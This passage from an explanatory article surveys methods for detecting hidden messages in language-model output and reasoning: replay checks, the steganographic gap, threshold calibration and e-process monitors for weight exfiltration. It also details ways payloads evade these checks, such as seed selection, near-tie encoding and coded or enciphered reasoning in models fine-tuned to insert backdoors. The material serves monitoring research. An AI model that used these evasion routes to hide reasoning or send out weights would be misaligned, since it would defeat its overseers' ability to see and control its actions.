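All these limits assume that the thief can't influence the seed. A thief who could keep trying seeds would need about 256 attempts to find one whose honest output happens to encode a chosen 8 bits, and every token would then pass the replay. Rinberg and colleagues recommend long seeds, random numbers derived with a secret key, and a cap on retries. Prompts are harder to control. A thief might find some that produce far more near-ties than ordinary chat does, and Rinberg and colleagues don't determine how many such prompts exist.

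### False alarms, and messages that replay can't expose

A failed replay doesn't show that the logged tokens contain a message, since bugs and 4-bit rounding also cause failures. For that rounding on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR has an AUROC of 0.9993 after 300 tokens. (If only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms count, the figure is 0.977, and it takes about 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.)

An unmodified model run with different software can score worse than a model rounded to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues normally used vLLM, but when they ran the original Qwen model with HuggingFace's software, its average Token-DiFR score was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model. They left the HuggingFace runs out of their main definition of normal behaviour for Qwen, so the strong results for that model depend on the operator and verifier using similar software.

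They also tested five public services offering Llama-3.1-8B. They set the temperature to zero, so each service should always have chosen the top token, and no seed was needed. Groq's output was close to the original model's, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation format with older standing instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. An investigator looking for stolen weights would first have to rule out such differences in setup.

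Replay can fail to detect a message when the model itself learned to write it, as Westphal and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. An exact copy of the fine-tuned model removes the model difference, but it also reproduces the message, so the tokens match and the payload goes undetected. If the verifier uses the base model instead, many tokens will not match, but the same would be true after ordinary fine-tuning, so the mismatches don't show that there is a payload.

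### Comparing readers instead of texts

Anwar and colleagues propose a method for cases where no one knows what clean text would look like. Hidden information is only worth sending if it helps someone who can decode it, so they measure how much a text improves the performance of two readers. The receiver may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted reader who doesn't.

Both readers attempt the same task with and without the text. If $U$ is a reader's performance, such as the percentage of correct answers, the text's usefulness to that reader is

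$$I = U(\text{with the text}) - U(\text{without the text})$$

The steganographic gap is the receiver's $I$ minus the sentinel's. Dividing by the receiver's $I$ gives a normalised gap, which is the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver gets:

$$\tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sentinel}}}{I_{\text{receiver}}}$$

When the suspect is a model reasoning in writing, it is both the sender and the receiver. The investigator gives this reasoning to both the suspect and the sentinel and tells them to answer without reasoning further.

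In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using code words. The first model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The second could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The second model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and raised the accuracy of the first model, acting as sentinel, by 37, for a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that had learned no code words, and close to zero when a model served as its own sentinel.

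They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model had to solve programming problems while adding a backdoor, and the readers had to extract the backdoor's secret trigger from the model's reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. This test is more realistic than their simplest experiment, in which the sentinel read an enciphered text and the receiver read the original, which almost guaranteed a gap.

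These experiments show that the measure responds to codes, but only to ones a person would notice, such as a page of cipher or a coin that lands on "Moon". Anwar and colleagues argue that the method would also work on perfectly secure steganography, because it doesn't rely on the text looking unusual. The argument is sound in principle if the receiver can use the message, but none of these experiments tested a fluent, distribution-preserving payload.

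The result also depends on the task. When the words in some mathematical reasoning were enciphered but the numbers were left readable, the gap was near zero for solving the problem but large for detecting whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. An investigator who used only the problem-solving task would miss the hidden content.

Differences between models can still affect the result, since a gap may reflect the readers' abilities instead of a code. A weak sentinel can gain more from a clear explanation than the receiver does, because it had more to learn, and this makes the gap negative. Anwar and colleagues saw this in summaries of loan applications whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality. The summaries brought both readers to 88% accuracy at predicting the decision, but the sentinel had started lower and gained twice as much, so the normalised gap was −1. A real code could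 go unnoticed if a weak sentinel gained enough from the ordinary content.

The relationship between the models matters as well as their strength. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps on the GPT-4.1 cipher than those based on GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family could partly decode it. The best sentinel would have the receiver's other abilities but be unable to decode the hidden message. An earlier checkpoint of the receiver is a natural candidate, but the investigator then has to assume that later training added the code and changed little else.

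Anthropic has used a paraphrase as the baseline instead. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic researchers had another model paraphrase a trained model's reasoning, then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, their wording may have carried hidden information, but the paraphrase could also have dropped a legitimate step. The test can also miss a code if it survives paraphrasing, as some do, or if the base model doesn't learn to read it.

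To measure the gap, an investigator needs a text and a reference model, and must also be able to give the same text to both readers, observe what they do without real-world consequences, and see the benefit during the test. Written reasoning usually meets these conditions, although the test would miss a message meant for later use. The measurement is poorly suited to stolen weights, because the receiver is a thief's computer elsewhere. The model that wrote the text has no key and gains nothing from the hidden bits, so its gap would be zero however much data was sent out.

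## How should a threshold be set, and what does an alarm mean?

For any baseline, someone must choose how far above it a text has to score before the test flags it. That threshold determines the false-positive rate.

### Calibrating on clean text

The observer collects clean texts from the suspect model, generated for the same task, with the same settings and at a similar length. The observer scores these texts and sets the threshold so that only a small share, such as 1%, score higher.

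Conformal calibration makes this procedure exact even for small collections. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies it to detectors of machine-written text, as do Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?* In both, the clean texts are human, but the method works equally well with clean model output. If the observer has $m$ clean texts and $k$ of them score at least as high as the new text, then

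$$p = \frac{1 + k}{m + 1}$$

The test flags the new text if $p$ is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate. With 199 clean texts and a rate of 1%, it flags a text if at most one of the 199 scores at least as high. A new clean text is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top two. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the new text comes from the same source as the others. With fewer than 99 clean texts, no valid 1% threshold exists, because even a text that outscores all of them has a $p$ above 0.01.

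The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the collections the observer might have drawn, so a threshold set from any one collection can have a different rate. In Janga and Zhan's simulations, thresholds set from 100 texts had actual false-positive rates between 0.02% and 3.7% in 95% of cases. With 1,000 texts, the range was between 0.5% and 1.8%. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector for AI-generated ideas in long documents, uses a threshold only if at least 25 false positives are expected in the calibration set. For a 1% rate, that requires at least 2,500 clean texts.

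The false-alarm rate that Dimgba and Williams report for their strict threshold is very uncertain. The detector flagged 1 of 104 clean answers, or 0.96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 5.2%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the answers came from at most 20 prompts and so weren't fully independent.

### Using a threshold on other texts

A threshold's false-alarm rate can change when the detector is used on different texts. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, set thresholds for eight detectors to flag at most 5% of human texts in one benchmark. At those thresholds, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of human texts in another benchmark, and Binoculars flagged 30%. Plain log-likelihood flagged only 4%, but it caught only 7% of the machine texts.

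Model output has the same problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a safety filter that scores text similarity. During calibration, the filter flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. After the request templates and source formats changed, the filter at the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another.

Mixing several kinds of text in the calibration set doesn't solve this, because a threshold that gives the intended rate for the whole mix can still give the wrong rate for individual kinds. Janga and Zhan set a threshold to flag 5% of a mix of encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. For 50-token passages, the log-likelihood test then flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of the news.

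A change in length has a similar effect. If clean texts have the same mean score at every length, a threshold that gives 1% false positives at one length gives 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter. The rate rises further if short texts are also more surprising, as they usually are. Under GPT-2, Janga and Zhan's machine-written passages had a mean surprisal of 3.00 (standard deviation 0.46) at 200 tokens and 5.35 (standard deviation 1.15) at 10, apparently in natural-log units. If those passages were the clean texts in a payload test, a threshold set for 1% false positives at 200 tokens would flag about 87% of them at 10 tokens. Janga and Zhan's detector flagged predictable text instead, so the same effect lowered its false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to 1%.

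Ivanova and colleagues suggest collecting clean reasoning from an untrusted model in areas where someone can verify its answers, then flagging reasoning elsewhere if its perplexity is, say, more than three standard deviations from the mean. If perplexity is normally distributed, this would flag about 0.3% of clean reasoning, but only if the distribution is the same in both areas. They warn that one threshold may not work across contexts, and that any small change to the prompt or the model's weights could move the mean. A payload test has another difficulty, because a correct answer doesn't show that its wording is free of hidden bits.

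### How much text does a test need?

In the toy example, the payload raises mean surprisal by 0.28 bits per token. The surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of about 1.45 bits, roughly five times as large, so the observer has to average over many tokens. Janga and Zhan give a formula for the minimum number:

$$n = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{z_{\text{FP}}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\text{det}}\,\sigma_1}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

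Here $\Delta$ is the payload shift, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations for single tokens of clean text and stegotext. The $z$ values come from the bell curve and are 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate and 1.28 for 90% detection. The factor $\rho$ is 1 if the tokens are independent and smaller if neighbouring tokens tend to be surprising together. For independent tokens and a known clean mean,

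$$n = \left(\frac{(2.33 + 1.28) \times 1.45}{0.28}\right)^2 \approx 350$$

If the observer has to estimate the clean mean from one clean text of equal length, each text needs about 700 tokens. Dependence between tokens also increases the length needed. In Janga and Zhan's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring tokens gave a $\rho$ of 0.54, which would raise the requirement from 350 tokens to 650.

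Halving the payload shift quadruples the number of tokens needed to detect it. A single awkward synonym in a 256-token answer might raise the mean by 0.02 bits. With the same standard deviation, detecting that shift from the mean alone would take about 68,000 tokens, or nearly 270 such answers.

### Variation that longer texts don't remove

These calculations assume that every clean text has the same underlying mean. In practice a recipe may be more predictable than a poem throughout, however long both are. If the underlying means of clean documents have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the score of an $n$-token text has a variance of

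$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A longer text shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect on the toy example at a 1% false-positive rate, assuming both kinds of variation follow bell curves.

| Standard deviation of clean means | Detection at 350 tokens | Detection limit for very long texts | Tokens needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90% | 100% | 350 |
| 0.05 bits | 76% | 99.9% | 600 |
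| 0.10 bits | 45% | 68% | no length is enough |
| 0.20 bits | 15% | 18% | no length is enough |

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a related result for a model that scores its own output. As a text gets longer, its mean surprisal approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions along that text. This average is random, because each word the model chooses affects what it predicts next. A longer text therefore gives a more precise measurement of its own average entropy, which may differ from that of other texts.

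Janga and Zhan's data show how large this variation can be. The standard deviation fell from 1.15 at 10 tokens to 0.46 at 200, but it would have fallen to 0.26 if passages differed only through independent token noise. Using the formula above to split the variance, we get a $\tau$ of about 0.39 in natural-log units, or 0.56 bits, which is twice the payload shift in the toy example. This is a rough estimate, and it covers two generators, several sampling settings and three kinds of text, so one model on one task should vary less. But it suggests that their projection of 80% detection of machine text at around 1,100 tokens is optimistic, because it treats all the variation as shrinking with length.

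An observer with an exact copy of the suspect model can remove this variation from the scores of clean text. At each position, the observer uses Q from the copy to calculate the expected surprisal under R, then subtracts it from the observed surprisal. Clean text then has an expected score of zero, whatever its subject. Subtracting R's own entropy instead removes only part of the variation, because the difference between the two models also varies between documents.

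### How many alarms are real?

Dimgba and Williams's strict threshold caught 49% of the token-rank messages and flagged 0.96% of clean answers. If one text in 10,000 carries such a message, then 100 texts in a million would carry one, and the test would catch 49 of them. It would also flag about 9,600 of the 999,900 clean texts, so about one alarm in 200 would be real.

At the same false-positive rate, even a test that caught every message would be right in only about one of every 100 alarms, so the low detection rate is not the main reason most alarms are false. With 49% detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.005% for half the alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is that low would take around 60,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

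This result is uncertain because the false-positive rate is uncertain. About one alarm in six would be real if the rate were 0.02%, the bottom of the confidence interval, and about one in 1,100 if it were 5.2%.

In the experiment, 156 of the 157 alarms were correct, because three quarters of the texts carried a message and a character scan caught a third of those. Alarms would be much less accurate on ordinary traffic, where hidden messages are rarer. Dimgba and Williams cite a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson that makes the same point about alarms in computer security.

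Bayes' rule separates what the test contributes from what was already likely:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

For token-rank messages, the last fraction is 51, so an alarm is substantial evidence of a message even though most alarms are false. For synonym messages, the detector flagged encoded and clean answers equally often, so the fraction is 1 and an alarm in this sample was no evidence of a synonym message.

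### Combining texts and users

Repeated alarms from the same source are much more informative than a single alarm. Suppose that one user in 10,000 hides a token-rank message in every text, and the observer investigates anyone with at least three alarms in ten texts. If each text's result is independent, this rule flags 94% of these users and about 0.01% of the others. Nearly half the flagged users would be hiding messages, whereas only one in 200 alarms on single texts would be correct.

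Averaging scores across texts also reduces the variation between texts, which remains even when each text is longer. In the toy example, if the mean scores of clean texts have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, no single text gives 90% detection, however long it is. Eight independent texts of 350 tokens are enough to reach that rate, because their differences in subject and style tend to cancel out.

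The texts must be independent, though, and one user's texts often aren't. Someone who always asks for poetry may have a high average in every conversation, and averaging over more conversations won't lower it. Under the three-alarm rule, if a user's usual subject raises the false-positive rate from 0.96% to 2.5%, the chance of three false alarms in ten texts becomes 16 times as high. The best comparison is with clean texts generated from that user's own prompts.

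A sender can also make detection harder by putting payloads in only some texts. If one text in ten carries a payload, the average score shifts a tenth as much as it would if every text did, and an observer who relies on the average needs about 100 times as many texts to detect the shift. Counting unusually high scores may then work better, if the individual payloads are large enough to produce them.

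### Checking after every text

Each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent clean texts. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 100 texts at or below 1%, each text gets a threshold of 0.01%. The observer must fix the number of checks in advance, which is impossible for a server that runs indefinitely. The same correction applies when an observer tries several scores on one text and reports the most suspicious one.

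*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) instead uses an e-process, which works like the bankroll of a gambler who bets that something is wrong. The bankroll starts at 1, and after each response the monitor multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if the traffic is clean. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the bankroll ever reaches 200 on clean traffic is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks.

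Their monitor combines this with fixed-seed replay. Most clean responses from three of their four models contain at least one token that differs from the replay, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence. The monitor also measures how far ahead the expected token was, because rounding rarely explains a mismatch when the lead was wide. It uses seven minimum leads, each with its own bankroll, and raises an alarm when the average of the seven bankrolls reaches 200.

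For a single minimum lead, the factor after each response is

$$E = 1 + \lambda\,(A - q^{+})$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response contains a mismatch at or above that lead and 0 otherwise. The stake $\lambda$ depends only on earlier responses. The rate $q^{+}$ is a cautious upper estimate of how often clean responses contain such a mismatch. If $q^{+}$ is 10% and the stake is 2, a mismatch multiplies the bankroll by 2.8 and its absence multiplies it by 0.8. When mismatches occur in 10% of responses, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If tampering raises the rate to 40%, the bankroll typically reaches 200 after about 19 responses.

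Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated the clean rates from 125 responses per model. A type of mismatch that never occurred in those responses would get a $q^{+}$ of 5.6%, because so few responses can't rule out a rate that high. Using such a high value slows detection but keeps the false-alarm limit valid. They allowed a 0.5% chance that at least one of the seven estimates is too low, which brings the total false-alarm limit to 1%.

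When the thief couldn't see the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the monitor detected every simulated stream of responses, with a median delay of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method labels "dangerous", and it flagged every clean stream and none of the tampered ones. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine tokens into an alarm, so this is a failure of one possible rule rather than of their whole system.

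A thief who knew the seed could hide the entire payload in near-ties, which made detection harder. The monitor still caught this thief in every stream from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose clean output has more mismatches, the monitor never caught the thief within 250 responses at 0.030 bits per token. Those 250 responses could carry about 2,100 bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

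No clean stream caused a false alarm, but all 1,000 clean streams for each model reused the same 250 responses in different combinations, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would provide. The long-run guarantee depends on the mathematical proof and its assumptions.

An observer could use the same method for a likelihood test by replacing the mismatch with another event, such as a mean surprisal above a threshold fixed in advance. The observer would still have to calibrate the test to learn how often that event occurs in clean text. Tests for watermarks, which are statistical signals that some developers add to a model's output, can avoid this step. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses statistics whose distribution in unwatermarked text is already known. An observer looking for an unknown payload does not know the equivalent distribution in advance.

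### What the guarantees cover

Conformal and anytime-valid methods limit how often clean text causes an alarm, as long as that text continues to resemble the calibration text. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues take this to mean the same mix of prompts, the same model, and the same hardware and software. A software update can break the guarantee, and so can users who change their prompts in response to earlier answers. The 1% false-alarm limit also applies to each monitor separately, so a company with 100 independent monitors could have up to a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

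The calibration text must also be free of hidden messages. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume a trusted period before any tampering. If a thief was already active during that period, the payload becomes part of the baseline, and the monitor checks only for further changes. This assumption is hardest to justify when the model itself is the suspected sender.

An alarm is evidence that the traffic no longer matches the calibration text. The cause could be a payload, a new type of user or a faulty server, and a false-alarm limit of 1% doesn't mean that an alarm has a 99% chance of being a payload. For a likelihood test, the observer can investigate by running the same prompts through a trusted copy of the model with the current software. If the new answers score as high as the originals, the prompts or an ordinary change to the system probably explain the alarm. If they score lower, something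 on the original server is affecting its choice of tokens, whether a payload or a wrong setting.
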